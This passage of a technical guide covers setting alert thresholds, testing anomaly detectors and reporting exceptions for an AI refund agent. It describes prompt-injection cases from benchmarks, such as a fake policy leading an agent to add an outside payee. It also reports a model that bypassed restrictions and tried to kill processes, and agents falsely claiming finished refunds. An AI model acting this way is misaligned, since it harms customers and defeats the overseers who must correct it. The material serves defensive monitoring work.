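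If a detector does report probabilities, they may need correcting for the base rate of errors. TrajAD's training data, for example, contained equal numbers of faulty and correct sessions. Suppose a verifier trained on such data gives a refund a 90% chance of being wrong, which means odds of 9 to 1. Correct decisions outnumber errors by 199 to 1 at the retailer, so the odds become 9 to 199 and the probability falls to 4.3%. The 2.8% threshold corresponds to 85% before correction. Elkan proves the general form of this correction, which assumes that the training data and the real decisions differ only in the proportion of errors. If the errors in the training data were easier to recognise than real ones, the corrected probability would still be wrong.

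### Severe and irreversible actions

A single probability threshold would suit few of the retailer's decisions, because L varies from refund to refund. With the same $5 review and 90% correction rate, a $20 refund is worth reviewing only if its chance of being wrong exceeds 28%. For a $2,500 refund, the threshold is 0.22%.

Elkan gives a similar example for card payments. Refusing a legitimate payment costs the bank $20 in annoyance, refusing a fraudulent one gains it $20, approving a legitimate one earns 2% of the amount, and approving a fraudulent one loses the full amount. On these figures, the bank should refuse a $100 payment if the chance of fraud exceeds about 15%, and a $1,000 payment if the chance exceeds about 4%.

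Errors that nobody can repair later need a low threshold. If the agent wrongly refuses a refund, the customer can complain and still get her money, so missing the error may cost less than the amount of the refund. If the agent sends $2,500 to a fraudster by bank transfer, the retailer may lose all of it.

The review also has to happen before the action. Suppose that a review before the transfer prevents 90% of the loss, but a review the next day recovers only 10%. The threshold rises from 0.22% before payment to 2% afterwards because a late review achieves less, even though the payment is equally risky. The retailer should therefore hold suspicious transfers and apply the lower threshold while it can still stop them.

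The 0.22% threshold is below the base rate of 0.5%, so the retailer should hold every large transfer, whatever its score, unless large transfers are safer than the average decision. Ten such transfers a day would take up a tenth of the reviewers' time. If delaying a payment also costs $10 in goodwill, the threshold rises to 15/2,250, or 0.67%, and the retailer should hold only transfers that are riskier than average.

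These calculations use average losses, which are hard to estimate for rare disasters. In *Assured Autonomy*, Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026) argue that average performance is a weak guide where rare failures account for most of the harm. They propose that a system respond in stages, narrowing the actions it permits when a measurement passes a hard limit, falling back to cautious rules if this keeps happening, and requiring human authorisation if the risk stays high. The paper does not test these rules on real agents.

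### Thresholds from past scores

A new agent may have too few known errors for the retailer to estimate probabilities, but the retailer can still limit false alerts if it has a sample of past sessions that reviewers found acceptable. The simplest method is to use a percentile of those sessions' scores. If 0.70% of them scored above some value, the retailer can set the threshold there and expect about 70 false alerts a day.

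In a small sample, however, the highest percentiles depend on a handful of sessions. A conformal p-value takes the sample's size into account. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, study this method, which compares a new score with n past scores:

p-value = (1 + number of past scores at least as high) / (n + 1)

Suppose the retailer has 999 acceptable past sessions, four of which scored at least 4.1. The coffee-machine session, which scored 4.1, has a p-value of 5/1,000, or 0.5%. It raises an alert if the retailer reports every session with a p-value of 0.70% or less. If 120 of the past sessions scored at least 1.6, the correct television refund has a p-value of 12.1% and raises no alert.

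With this method, an acceptable new session has at most a 0.70% chance of raising an alert, provided the old and new sessions are exchangeable, meaning that every order in which they could have occurred is equally likely. The new score is then equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in the ranking, so its chance of being among the top k is k/(n + 1), or less if there are ties. This holds however the detector calculates its scores.

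The guarantee covers only false alerts. A detector that assigned scores at random would satisfy it but catch only about 0.70% of the errors. A p-value of 0.5% means that about one acceptable session in 200 would look at least this unusual. It does not mean that the session has a 99.5% chance of being wrong, because that chance also depends on the base rate of errors.

With n past sessions, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1). An alert threshold of 0.70% therefore needs at least 142 past sessions. With 141, the smallest p-value is 0.704%, so no session could raise an alert, while with 142 it is 0.699%. At that size, a new session has to score higher than all 142 to raise an alert, so one odd session in the sample can set the score that every later session must exceed.

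Bates and colleagues also warn that the guarantee holds on average over all the samples a company might have drawn, so the false-positive rate with the company's own sample can be higher or lower. With 142 cases, there is about a one-in-seven chance that the actual rate is more than 1.4%, twice the intended rate. With 9,999 cases, it would usually lie between 0.54% and 0.87%. Bates and colleagues offer stricter p-values that hold for the company's own sample with a chosen probability, such as 90%, but using them generally means catching fewer real anomalies.

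The retailer may care more about the share of alerts that are false than about the false-positive rate. Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach (2026), in *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python*, use the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to limit that share. Suppose the retailer wants at most half of its alerts to be false. It sorts the day's 10,000 p-values and can report the 60 smallest if the 60th is no higher than 0.3%. If every decision were acceptable, about 30 would have p-values that low by chance, which is half of 60. The procedure reports the largest group that passes such a test. In an example with public space shuttle data, the target was 20% false alerts. The actual share was 18%, and the method found 99% of the anomalies. The target again holds only on average, and there may still be more alerts than the reviewers can handle.

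### When the guarantee fails

The refund agent's sessions are rarely exchangeable for long. Hennhöfer and colleagues point out that observations close together in time tend to be similar. If a faulty batch of televisions leads to a week of unusual but correct refunds, that week will produce more false alerts than we would expect from a sample taken in a quiet month.

A change in the mix of requests has a similar effect, but the retailer can sometimes correct for it. If electronics rises from 30% to 50% of requests and clothing falls from 70% to 50%, the retailer can count each past electronics session as 1.67 sessions and each clothing session as 0.71. This works only if normal behaviour within each category stays the same. Weighting cannot help when a product is absent from the past sessions or when a model update changes how the agent handles every request.

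The retailer also has to use separate sessions to train the detector and to set the threshold. A detector often gives lower scores to sessions it was trained on, so using those scores for comparison would make acceptable new sessions look more unusual than they are and raise too many alerts. The detector's scoring rule must also stay fixed, so the retailer needs new comparison scores whenever it retrains the detector.

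Errors in the comparison sample have the opposite effect. With 9,999 past sessions, a new session raises an alert if no more than 69 of them scored as high. If the 30 highest scores belong to undiscovered errors, no more than 39 acceptable sessions can have scored as high. The false-positive rate falls to about 0.4%, but the detector also misses more errors. A sample of old alerts that reviewers cleared would cause the same problem, because those sessions all scored high. The retailer should instead draw past sessions at random and have reviewers check them.

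Hennhöfer and colleagues suggest using a conformal martingale to detect when old and new sessions stop being comparable. This is a running total that grows when small p-values become too frequent. One version starts at 1 and multiplies the total by 0.5/√p for each new p-value, so a p-value of 1% multiplies it by 5 and one of 64% multiplies it by 0.625. If nothing has changed, the chance that the total ever reaches 100 is at most 1%. This limit holds only if each p-value is valid regardless of the earlier ones, which a single fixed sample does not ensure.

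### Raising the threshold to quiet the queue

Suppose alerts double to 200 a day after the payment service changes its software. The retailer can cut them back to 100 by raising the threshold. This may do little harm if the new software has only changed the format of its replies, but if it causes double payments, the higher threshold will hide some of them. A rule that reports the top 100 scores each day has the same weakness, because it produces 100 alerts even on a day with 500 errors.

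According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Complaint* (2018), U.S. Bank set part of its software for detecting money laundering to produce a fixed number of alerts each month instead of flagging every account above a certain level of risk. Some customers with high risk scores triggered no alert because others scored even higher. The government alleged that the bank limited alerts largely because it had too few investigators and did not want to pay for more.

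*Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018), from FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial-crimes agency, describes how the bank's staff regularly investigated a sample of cases just below the alert limits. In November 2011 they concluded that an average of 50% of these cases over the past year had led to a report of suspicious activity. Such a report does not prove a crime, but if half the cases below a threshold warrant one, the threshold is too high. The bank kept the limits and ended the testing in April 2012.

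A later review, mostly of six-month periods in 2013 and 2014, led the bank to file 1,528 late reports on more than $318 million of suspicious activity that it had missed by suppressing alerts. FinCEN fined the bank $185 million for this and other failures. One of the bank's rules had blocked new alerts on any account that had produced one in the previous 90 days, even if the earlier alert had led to a report. If the retailer muted repeat alerts on a customer in the same way, it would get no new alerts on a fraudster whose first claim had already aroused suspicion.

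Giving the detector better information can sometimes shorten the review queue without a higher threshold. In another trial at Snowflake, the detector initially found risky activity by every participant in about 6,000 sessions of security testing, but raised no alerts once it accounted for the testers' permissions. The retailer could give its detector a list of recalled products so that the hotel's eighty kettles would no longer raise an alert. It should limit the exemption to those products, since exempting the hotel entirely would also exempt its false claims.

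### Recording each change

Dai and colleagues recommend setting thresholds as an explicit trade-off between missed cases, false alarms, delays and reviewers' workload, and logging the reason for every escalation. The retailer can keep the same kind of record for changes to its thresholds. If it moved from 239 alerts a day to 100, the entry might read:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Change | Report p-values up to 0.70% instead of 2% |
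| Reason | 239 alerts a day exceed the capacity of 100 |
| Reviews saved | 139 a day, worth $695 |
| Expected additional misses | 10 a day, with a preventable loss of $1,800 |
| Alternative considered | More reviewers |
| Exceptions | Large bank transfers keep their own threshold |
| Approval | Name of the manager responsible for refund losses |
| Expiry | Old threshold returns after 30 days unless the manager renews the change |

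The number of misses is an estimate, so the retailer should check it by reading a sample of the cases between the old and new thresholds. It expects about 7% of these to be errors. If reviewers find 30 errors in a sample of 200, instead of the expected 14, the change is costing about twice as much as the manager agreed to.

The manager who approves a threshold change should be responsible for the losses as well as the reviewers' workload, because a manager whose only target is a short queue can meet it by raising the threshold. As with baseline changes, each entry should also show the total change since the original setting.

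## Testing a detector before relying on it

The retailer needs a detector that catches 60% of the isolated errors and flags at most 0.70% of acceptable decisions. A supplier's benchmark results may not show whether its product can do this. Abbasi and colleagues audited eleven evaluations of detectors for hijacked or otherwise abnormal agents, including those of TraceAegis, Praetor, Trajectory Guard and TrajAD. A hijacked agent follows instructions an attacker planted in something it reads, such as an email. In test sets that mixed good and bad sessions, 16% to 86% of the samples were bad, compared with 0.5% of the retailer's decisions. No evaluation varied that share, and six didn't test on data from a second source. The audit was not a systematic review, so it may have missed some detectors.

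### What AUROC measures

Researchers often summarise a detector's performance by its AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots recall against the false-positive rate at every threshold. The area equals the chance that a randomly chosen bad session scores higher than a randomly chosen acceptable one, with ties counting half. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and random scores give about 0.5.

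For example, if two bad sessions score 4.1 and 1.2, and three acceptable ones score 1.6, 0.9 and 0.5, there are six pairs of one bad and one acceptable session. The bad session scores higher in five of them, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83.

Because each comparison uses one session of each kind, AUROC does not depend on the base rate. It also covers thresholds that the retailer would never use. A detector could rank all 50 of the day's isolated errors just below the top 2% of acceptable decisions. Each error would outrank 98% of the acceptable decisions, so the AUROC would be 0.98. But the 199 highest scores would all belong to acceptable decisions, so reviewers who read the top 100 cases would find none of the errors.

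### The benchmarks and detectors

Abbasi and colleagues tested detectors on two benchmarks. One is *AgentDrift*, which is unrelated to the Agent Drift index described earlier. Pinjari and Saint-Germain (2026) used a language model to write its 12,536 sessions, which cover five fields, including email and banking. In 5,536 of them, the agent obeys a planted instruction. In one of these, a customer asks about loan fees, and the fee lookup returns a fake policy with an instruction to send her details to an outside address for verification. The agent then registers that address as a payment beneficiary.

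In 1,500 more sessions, the agent reads such an instruction and refuses to follow it. Another 1,500 are hard negatives, legitimate sessions that resemble attacks. In one, an email asks the reader to forward a document to an audit address, but the address belongs to the user's own company. The other 4,000 sessions are routine.

The second benchmark, AgentDojo, supplied recorded runs of five language models on office, travel, banking and messaging tasks. The main test used 2,294 successful attacks and 392 runs without an attack.

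The researchers trained five main detectors. The first used only ten measures of behaviour, such as session length, and the second added counts of calls to each tool. The third was a recurrent network that read the order of tool calls along with the ten measures. The fourth used embeddings of each step, and the fifth used the words in the full record. The researchers set each detector's threshold at the score that 80% of the attacked training sessions reached, and did not adjust it on test data.

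They also tested AlignmentCheck without training it. This language-model monitor compares actions with the user's request, and they ran it with the open model Llama 3.3 70B and with Claude Sonnet 5.5. Under its released rule, AlignmentCheck flags a session if it flags any step.

### Precision when attacks are rare

On AgentDrift, the detector that combined behaviour with tool counts had an AUROC of 0.879. At its threshold, it caught 77.1% of attacks and flagged 19.2% of acceptable sessions. About half the test sessions were attacks, so roughly 80% of its alerts were correct. If only 2% of sessions were attacks, 7.6% of its alerts would be correct, or about 12 false alerts for every true one. At the retailer's base rate, the same detector would flag 39 errors and 1,910 acceptable decisions a day.

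The recurrent network did better, with an AUROC of 0.936 and a precision of 23.8% at a 2% attack rate. However, it caught only 68.2% of the test attacks, compared with 80% in training at the same threshold.

Precision also depends on which acceptable sessions are in the test. The combined detector flagged 11.8% of routine sessions and 38.7% of hard negatives. At a 2% attack rate, its precision would be 11.7% if all the acceptable sessions were routine and 3.9% if all were hard negatives. A supplier could raise its reported precision by leaving out the hard negatives.

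*Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* (2026) found that 39.4% to 57.9% of alarms from mainstream agent monitors were for safe sessions. A company can't apply that range to its own agents unless it knows how common unsafe sessions were in the test and what the safe ones looked like.

### Unknown tools

Abbasi and colleagues define tool coverage as the share of tool calls in a test that use a tool found in the normal training sessions. To lower coverage, they hid the names of randomly chosen tools from the trained detectors.

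When every tool was known, the recurrent network ranked sessions best, followed by the combined detector and then the behaviour-only detector. The order reversed when every tool was hidden. The behaviour-only detector stayed at 0.830, while the combined detector fell to 0.787 and the recurrent network to 0.674. The switch came when about half the calls involved unknown tools. The recurrent network's false-positive rate, the share of acceptable sessions it flagged, rose from 4.5% to 73.7%.

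The cause was the way the network handles unknown tools. It represents each known tool by a list of numbers learned in training, and it uses one extra list for any unknown tool. The training sessions contained no unknown tools, so the network never learned useful values for that extra list. The combined detector had a similar problem. If a session contained only unknown tools, all its tool counts were zero, and the detector's weights counted those zeros as evidence of an attack.

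Hiding a random 20% of tool names during training taught the network to handle missing names. Its AUROC fell only to 0.794 with every tool hidden, and its false-positive rate stayed between 5% and 7%. This training did not reduce performance when all the tools were known. The crossing point of one half may not apply elsewhere, because a related test on AgentDojo's recorded runs did not consistently reproduce the reversal between the combined and behaviour-only detectors.

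Thresholds can fail even when a detector has no untrained inputs. The step-embedding detector can represent a tool name it has never seen. When the researchers left a field out of training, the detector still ranked sessions well, but its false-positive rate rose from 0.1% to as much as 10.6%, depending on the field, and it caught only 34.5% of attacks in banking.

Detectors can also perform worse on new tasks. In *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic*, Zavrak (2026) tested a detector that used tool names and basic facts about each call. Its AUROC was 0.898 when the training and test sessions came from the same tasks, but 0.640 when the test tasks were new. Zavrak attributes the gap to detectors memorising which tools belong to each task. On AgentDrift, new tasks made little difference because all the tasks in a field share the same tools.

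### Moving to another benchmark

The trained detectors lost almost all their value when Abbasi and colleagues moved them from AgentDrift to AgentDojo. The table gives their AUROC.

| Detector | AgentDrift | AgentDojo, after training on AgentDrift | AgentDojo, after training on AgentDojo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour only | 0.830 | 0.482 | 0.741 |
| Behaviour and tool counts | 0.879 | 0.473 | 0.797 |
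| Recurrent network | 0.936 | 0.513 | 0.840 |
| Step embeddings | 0.998 | 0.481 | 0.956 |
| Words | 0.999 | 0.520 | 0.996 |

None of the detectors trained on AgentDrift ranked AgentDojo sessions better than chance. The last column shows that AgentDojo was not simply too hard, although behaviour alone was a fairly weak signal there.

The word-based detector had learned patterns that came from how each benchmark was made. In AgentDrift's training data, "2026" appears in 74.2% of routine sessions and only 4.6% of attacked ones, a difference that has nothing to do with hijacking. Removing digits hardly changed the score, because many other words also distinguished the two groups in this way. In AgentDojo, 99.6% of successful attacks contain at least one of five fixed attack phrases, and no normal run contains any of them.

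Some behavioural measures had the same weakness. Attacked AgentDrift sessions tend to have shorter tool results, and even their harmless steps are short, which suggests that the shortness comes from the program that wrote them rather than from the attacks. When the researchers added 1,200 characters to each planted instruction, the combined detector's recall fell from 77.1% to 3.3%. They did not check whether the longer instructions would still hijack an agent.

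In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) studied classifiers of malicious prompts using 18 datasets. Six contained only malicious prompts and five only harmless ones, so a classifier could often get the right answer by recognising the dataset. According to Abbasi and colleagues, Fomin found that tests on pooled data overstated performance on an unseen dataset by 8.0 to 16.5 points.

AlignmentCheck did transfer to AgentDojo, where its AUROC was 0.930 with Llama and 0.934 with Claude. It receives no tool results, so it could not rely on the wording of the planted instructions. However, Meta had already evaluated AlignmentCheck on AgentDojo and may have refined it with that benchmark in mind.

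With Llama, the detector's released rule flagged 17.3% of normal AgentDojo runs. If 2% of runs were attacks, 9.6% of its alerts would be correct. With Claude, the rule flagged 3.8% of normal runs, and 32% of its alerts would be correct at the same attack rate (95% interval 20% to 59%). On AgentDrift, the Claude version flagged 31.3% of acceptable sessions, which would reduce that share to 5.4%. The retailer would therefore have to test, on its own sessions, the exact combination of model and instructions it planned to use.

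### Ordinary mistakes

Abbasi and colleagues studied one pair of benchmarks in one direction. AgentDrift is synthetic, and the step-embedding detector is their reconstruction of a published design. Most of their analyses repeated earlier ones whose approximate results they already knew. They made only the AlignmentCheck predictions before having any results. All the bad sessions were attacks, whereas the refund agent's isolated errors include ordinary mistakes.

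In *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, Dubey (2026) built monitors for ordinary agent failures. They learn only from healthy sessions, as a history-based refund detector would. When Dubey calibrated the main monitor on one agent model and used it on another with the same tasks and tools, its AUROC was 0.527 and it raised alarms on 75% of healthy sessions. After recalibration on the new model's sessions, the AUROC was 0.885. On another project's data, a monitor ranked sessions fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.745, but caught only 4.8% of failures at its intended 5% false-alarm rate.

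Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, studied customer-service agents that claimed to have completed a task when they had not, such as reporting a refund that never happened. A simple word-based detector had an AUROC of 0.913 on randomly chosen test sessions and 0.849 on new tasks. When Advani trained it on airline sessions and tested it on retail ones, or the reverse, its AUROC averaged 0.696. Adding 50 to 100 labelled examples of each kind from the new field raised this to 0.79–0.83. Detectors trained on sessions from 2024 models scored 0.68–0.73 on newer models.

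When it flagged 10% of sessions, a related detector caught 72% of the false claims with 50% precision. False claims made up about 7% of that test. At the retailer's base rate of 0.5%, precision would fall to about 6%.

Five language-model judges from 2024 and 2025 scored no higher than 0.65 on the same problem, though stronger models may do better. A judge's success at spotting hijacks, as with AlignmentCheck, is weak evidence that it can spot a refund that never happened.

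### An acceptance test for the refund detector

The retailer can replay recorded sessions through the detector without affecting any customer. The retailer should first write down its requirements of 60% recall and no more than 100 alerts a day. It can train the detector and set the threshold on three months of sessions, and test both on the following week. A later period is a fairer test than randomly chosen days because the detector will have to work on sessions that come after its training data.

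That week contains 70,000 decisions, with errors occurring at their real base rate. The retailer can count the alerts without labelling any decisions, and 1,400 alerts would mean 200 a day, twice what the reviewers can handle. If there are 700, the reviewers can read them all in a week, and the share that are errors is the detector's precision. They should check each decision against the returns policy instead of assuming that the agent's usual practice is right.

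Recall is harder to measure because nobody knows about most of the errors in the replay. A random sample would need about 10,000 decisions to include 50 isolated errors, far more than the reviewers can read. The retailer can instead plant errors in copies of correct sessions, as Liu and colleagues did for TrajAD. The planted errors could include a duplicate payment, a changed account number or a refund for goods that nobody bought.

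If a program writes the faulty sessions, the detector may recognise the program's style rather than the errors. The retailer should therefore have the same program rewrite an equal number of correct sessions without adding an error. If the detector flags many of those too, its recall on the planted errors is misleading.

The test should also include real errors, because planted ones may be easier to catch. In Dubey's tests, monitors that detected many planted failures missed all seven sessions in which an agent had silently given up. A simple check for an unfinished last step caught all seven. The retailer can collect real errors from complaints. It should also compare payments with orders, because a customer who receives $360 instead of $180 may not complain.

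Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* shows how results can differ between test sets. The company's automatic check blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real tool calls, which Anthropic counts as false positives. It missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data, but 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had exceeded its instructions. With so few real cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. Anthropic had also used those 52 cases to tune the first stage of the check, so the 17% figure may understate how often it misses such actions. The retailer should keep its final test cases out of tuning, and collect new ones if it changes the detector after seeing the results.

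The confidence interval can also change the retailer's decision. If the detector catches 130 of 200 planted errors, its recall is 65%, with a 95% interval of 58% to 71%, so its true recall may be below the required 60%. If it catches 260 of 400, its recall is still 65%, but the interval is 60.2% to 69.5%, so the detector passes because the whole interval is above 60%.

The retailer should collect legitimate cases that look suspicious, such as refunds for recalled products, late refunds that a manager approved and second payment attempts after the first was rejected, and report the false-positive rate for each kind. If the detector flags 30% of correct refunds for recalled products, a recall that brings 300 requests in a day will produce 90 alerts and leave room for only ten others.

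To test how the detector handles tools it has not seen, the retailer can remove every session that used one tool, such as the gift-card tool, from the training data, train the detector on the rest, and then score the removed sessions. It should also score them with a simple detector that ignores tool names. If the simple detector does better, the retailer should use it whenever the agent gets a new tool, at least until it has retrained the main detector.

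Fraudsters may adapt to the detector, but only one of the eleven evaluations, Praetor's, included attackers who adapted. Anthropic used internal and outside attackers to test its automatic check before making it the default. The retailer could ask a few employees to try to get false claims past the detector.

### Results that should stop deployment

Until the detector passes, the retailer should not rely on it to decide which refunds go unread. Human clerks can keep making the decisions, as they did during the trial period. Any of these results should stop deployment:

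| Test | Result that stops deployment |
|---|---|
| Replay of a later week | More than 100 alerts a day at the fixed threshold |
| Planted errors | Lower limit of the recall interval below 60% |
| Real past errors | Upper limit of the recall interval below 60% |
| Correct sessions rewritten by the program | Many more alerts than on the original sessions |
| Legitimate but suspicious cases | Enough alerts on an ordinary day to crowd out other cases |
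| Comparison with a simple rule | No more errors found in 100 reviews than with the rule |

The rule for real errors is more lenient because there will be fewer of them. If the detector catches 12 of 30, the confidence interval for its recall runs from 25% to 58%. Even the upper limit is too low, so the detector fails despite its 65% recall on planted errors.

Comparing the detector with a simple rule shows whether the detector is worth using. For the refund agent, the rule could be that total refunds may not exceed the price. In one of Dubey's tests, checks that recalculated an agent's totals caught 60% of failures with no false alarms in 63 healthy sessions, while the monitor caught 54% with 11 false alarms. Dubey had designed the checks after studying those failures, but they still caught 54% of failures in 120 later sessions, again with no false alarms.

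If the replay produces too many alerts, the retailer could raise the threshold until there are 100 a day, but it would then have to measure recall again. When Abbasi and colleagues reset thresholds on unlabelled sessions from a new field to restore the usual number of alerts, the recurrent network's recall fell to between 12% and 27% at a 2% attack rate.

A passing result applies only to the versions of the detector and agent that the retailer tested. If the retailer changes the detector, it can run the same planted errors and difficult cases through the new version. If it changes the agent, it should test the detector on the sessions produced when it reruns recent requests through the new agent. Dubey's monitor became useless when the model changed, even though the tasks and tools stayed the same, so the retailer should finish this test before the new agent starts making payments to customers.

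## Reporting exceptions to human overseers

Suppose the refund detector passes its tests and flags 100 decisions a day, of which 30 are errors. An alert prevents a loss only if somebody reads it in time, recognises the error and has the power to correct it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people must oversee agents while the agents run, because reviews of finished output miss many errors and tests before launch cannot cover every sequence of actions. But the retailer can't watch 10,000 sessions, so it must choose which exceptions should interrupt somebody and which can wait.

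### When to report

In interviews with 17 experienced developers, *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* found that they set limits before an agent started, planned the work with it, watched it run and reviewed the result. A company that relies on exceptions can likewise involve people before, during or after an action:

| Design | Decisions it suits | What delay costs |
|---|---|---|
| Approval before action | Rare, large or irreversible ones, such as a $2,500 bank transfer | An honest customer waits for the money |
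| Alert that pauses the agent | A session whose next step could add to the harm | The agent's legitimate work waits too |
| Immediate alert | Errors that someone can reverse for a few hours, such as a double card refund | The chance to reverse the error passes |
| Daily digest | Small errors that are easy to correct the next day | A repeated fault continues for up to a day |
| Trend report | Changes that no single case reveals, such as a rising approval rate | The drift continues until the next report |

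The cost of delay depends on whether an error repeats. One duplicate $80 refund costs the same whether the retailer discovers it at noon or the next morning, provided it can still recover the money. But if a software fault makes the agent pay every refund twice, and the agent approves 6,000 refunds a day averaging $80, the retailer loses $20,000 an hour. Stopping the payments within 15 minutes limits the loss to $5,000, compared with $480,000 if the retailer first learns of the fault from a digest 24 hours later.

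An immediate alert works only if someone is there to receive it. If the fault starts at 6 p.m. and the reviewers return at 9 a.m., the retailer loses $300,000. An automatic pause would prevent most of that loss, but a false alarm that stopped the whole agent for those 15 hours would delay about 6,250 customers. The retailer can reduce the delay by pausing only payments, so that the agent still looks up orders and prepares decisions.

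Requiring approval before an action prevents the most harm, but reviewers can check only a few actions carefully. In Anthropic's experiment, most testers approved a dangerous command that had been planted. The retailer should therefore reserve prior approval for cases like its ten large transfers a day.

*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) gives examples of the harm that late reports can do. In 54 of 60 cases of undetected failure, users had little or no time to intervene because the agent had already begun or completed the consequential action. In one case, an agent from the software company Lovable wrote a login check that blocked authorized users and admitted unauthorized ones. Nothing in the build and publishing process caught the mistake. More than 170 applications were published with it, and one exposed 18,697 user records. The paper collects failures, so its figures do not show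 how often agents fail in ordinary use.

### OpenAI's session monitor

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a monitor that can pause an agent's session and alert the user. OpenAI built it for a model designed to work alone for very long periods, after the model had bypassed restrictions during limited internal use and the company had suspended access. The monitor checks the whole session as it develops for signs that the model is evading a user's instruction or a safety boundary. After an alert, the user examines what happened and can let the model continue if the alarm was false. OpenAI also made it easier for users to inspect long sessions and see when the monitor had intervened.

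In the coffee-machine case, such a monitor could pause the agent after the first refund call got no reply. A reviewer would check the payment service's records, find the completed refund and tell the agent not to issue another. If the first refund had failed, the reviewer would let the agent continue, and the customer would have waited only a few extra minutes.

It matters who receives the alert. In OpenAI's case, the users are the company's own employees, who can judge whether the model has exceeded their instructions, although they also want it to finish their work. The refund agent's user is the customer, who has no reason to stop a second payment, so the retailer should send the alert to a reviewer instead.

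To test the new safeguards, OpenAI recreated a small set of internal tasks in which the model had previously misbehaved. The safeguards caught "considerably more" of its unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged every action they missed to be low in severity, but it gives no counts. The model did not necessarily repeat its earlier behaviour, because its output varies and the recreated environments were imperfect. The test does not measure false alarms, since OpenAI chose tasks that had gone wrong.

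The severity ratings should also be treated with some caution. One of the misses was a command that would have tried to stop every process the model had permission to stop on the machine, but it timed out before it ran. Its severity would be low if rated by the outcome, but might not be if rated by what the model attempted. The retailer should record both the outcome and the attempt, because an agent that tries to send $2,500 to the wrong account has made a serious error even if the bank rejects the transfer.

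OpenAI restored limited access after the test. It made the first version of the safeguards deliberately cautious and has since tuned them to interrupt users less often, which it says did not weaken them. It does not publish interruption rates from before or after the tuning. It reports no serious circumvention in the several weeks since it restored access, but it might not know about a serious case that the monitor missed.

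When a user resumes a paused session, that is some evidence that the pause was a false alarm. But users may also resume sessions by mistake or to save time, so the retailer should check a sample of resumed sessions before making the monitor less sensitive.

### Making a stop take effect

A warning is of little use if the reviewer cannot act on it. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* distinguishes advisory reviews from effective gates. In an advisory review, a person can record a rejection, but the agent can still carry out the action. An effective gate connects the person's decision to a mechanism that controls what the agent can do next.

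*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* examined 42 cases of failed intervention. In 17 of them, the interaction continued even though users had tried to interrupt it and their objections had reached the agent. A stop button should therefore do more than send the agent a message. At the retailer, it should cut off the agent's access to the payment tool. Staff can test this by pressing the button during a trial run and checking that no further payments go out.

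Stopping is also only one of the possible responses. Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, lists six that go beyond simply allowing or denying an action. The retailer could use them as follows:

| Response | Use in the refund process |
|---|---|
| Pause | Hold the session before the second payment |
| Escalate | Send a disputed case to the refund supervisor |
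| Narrow | Limit the agent to refunds below $100 during a fault |
| Modify | Change a proposed refund of $360 to $180 |
| Defer | Wait until the payment service confirms the first payment |
| Roll back | Cancel a refund that has already gone out |

Tallam tested the program that chooses among such responses, but not on a live agent. Rolling back is also less reliable than the other responses, because the payment service may reject a request to cancel a refund, and an email can't be taken back once a customer has read it.

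Each alert needs a deadline and an agreed default action in case no reviewer responds in time. Otherwise, the software's timeout setting will determine what happens. If no reviewer responds to a suspicious bank transfer within an hour, the alert can go to the supervisor, and the transfer should stay on hold until somebody decides. A retailer might let a $20 refund go ahead after an hour without a response, since the possible loss is small.

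An agent could also escalate cases by itself. *Think Before You Act* (Bandara, Gore and colleagues, 2026) proposes that an agent consult a set of rules before each consequential action, then proceed, correct itself or ask a person. This can help when the agent recognises that a request is unusual. But the paper acknowledges that a language model can reach different verdicts on the same question and that hostile text can mislead it. The refund agent also wouldn't escalate an error it doesn't recognise, such as the second payment in the coffee-machine session, which it treated as an ordinary retry.

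### What an alert should contain

A poor alert for the coffee-machine session might read:

> High-severity anomaly detected in refund agent. Session score: 4.1. Please review.

The reviewer would have to find the session, work out what was unusual and check whether anyone could still reverse it. The word "high" adds little, since every alert comes from an unusually high score. A better alert would give the reviewer most of what the decision requires:

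| Item | Content |
|---|---|
| What happened | The agent refunded $360 for a coffee machine that cost $180. The payment service's books show two completed refunds of $180, at 10:31 and 10:32. |
| What the customer asked for | Her money back, because the machine had stopped working nine days after delivery |
| Step to examine | The second refund call. The first had received no reply. |
| Departure from the baseline | The agent paid 2.0 times the price. In past approved refunds, the average was 0.97 and the standard deviation 0.10. |
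| Overall score | 4.1. Of 999 acceptable past sessions, four scored as high. |
| What someone can still undo | The payment service can cancel the second refund until 6 p.m. today. Nobody can recall the email, which mentions only $180. |
| Decision needed | Cancel the second refund, or record why it was correct |
| Who must act | The refund reviewer on duty, by 4 p.m. After that, the supervisor, by 5 p.m. |

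The reviewer can recognise the error from the first line without understanding the score. The payment service's 6 p.m. limit determines the deadlines. If the reviewer is busy, the supervisor has an hour to act, and another hour remains before the limit. The alert also names a single step to examine, because a reviewer who has to search a session of several hundred steps may spend most of the available time locating the error. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) treats locating and defining errors as a part of oversight that needs separate study.

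The alert includes evidence from the payment service, and the reviewer decides whether the refund was a mistake. Of the day's 100 alerts, 70 concern acceptable decisions, so if every alert labelled the refund a mistake, a reviewer who trusted the software too readily might cancel correct refunds. Deferring to automated recommendations without looking for independent evidence is called automation bias. It could also lead a reviewer to assume that the agent must have had a good reason to pay twice.

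An alert about an unusual but legitimate case should include any fact that might explain it. For example, a report on the hotel's refund for eighty kettles should mention the product recall, or the reviewer may waste time investigating the hotel.

### Reporting on the monitor

Individual alerts cover only the decisions that the detector flagged. The manager responsible for refund losses also needs to know what the detector examined and how it was set up. A daily summary could contain:

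| Item | Today |
|---|---|
| Decisions made, according to the payment and order systems | 10,000 |
| Decisions scored | 9,700 |
| Logging gap | 300 decisions, from a gateway failure between 2:10 and 2:53 a.m. |
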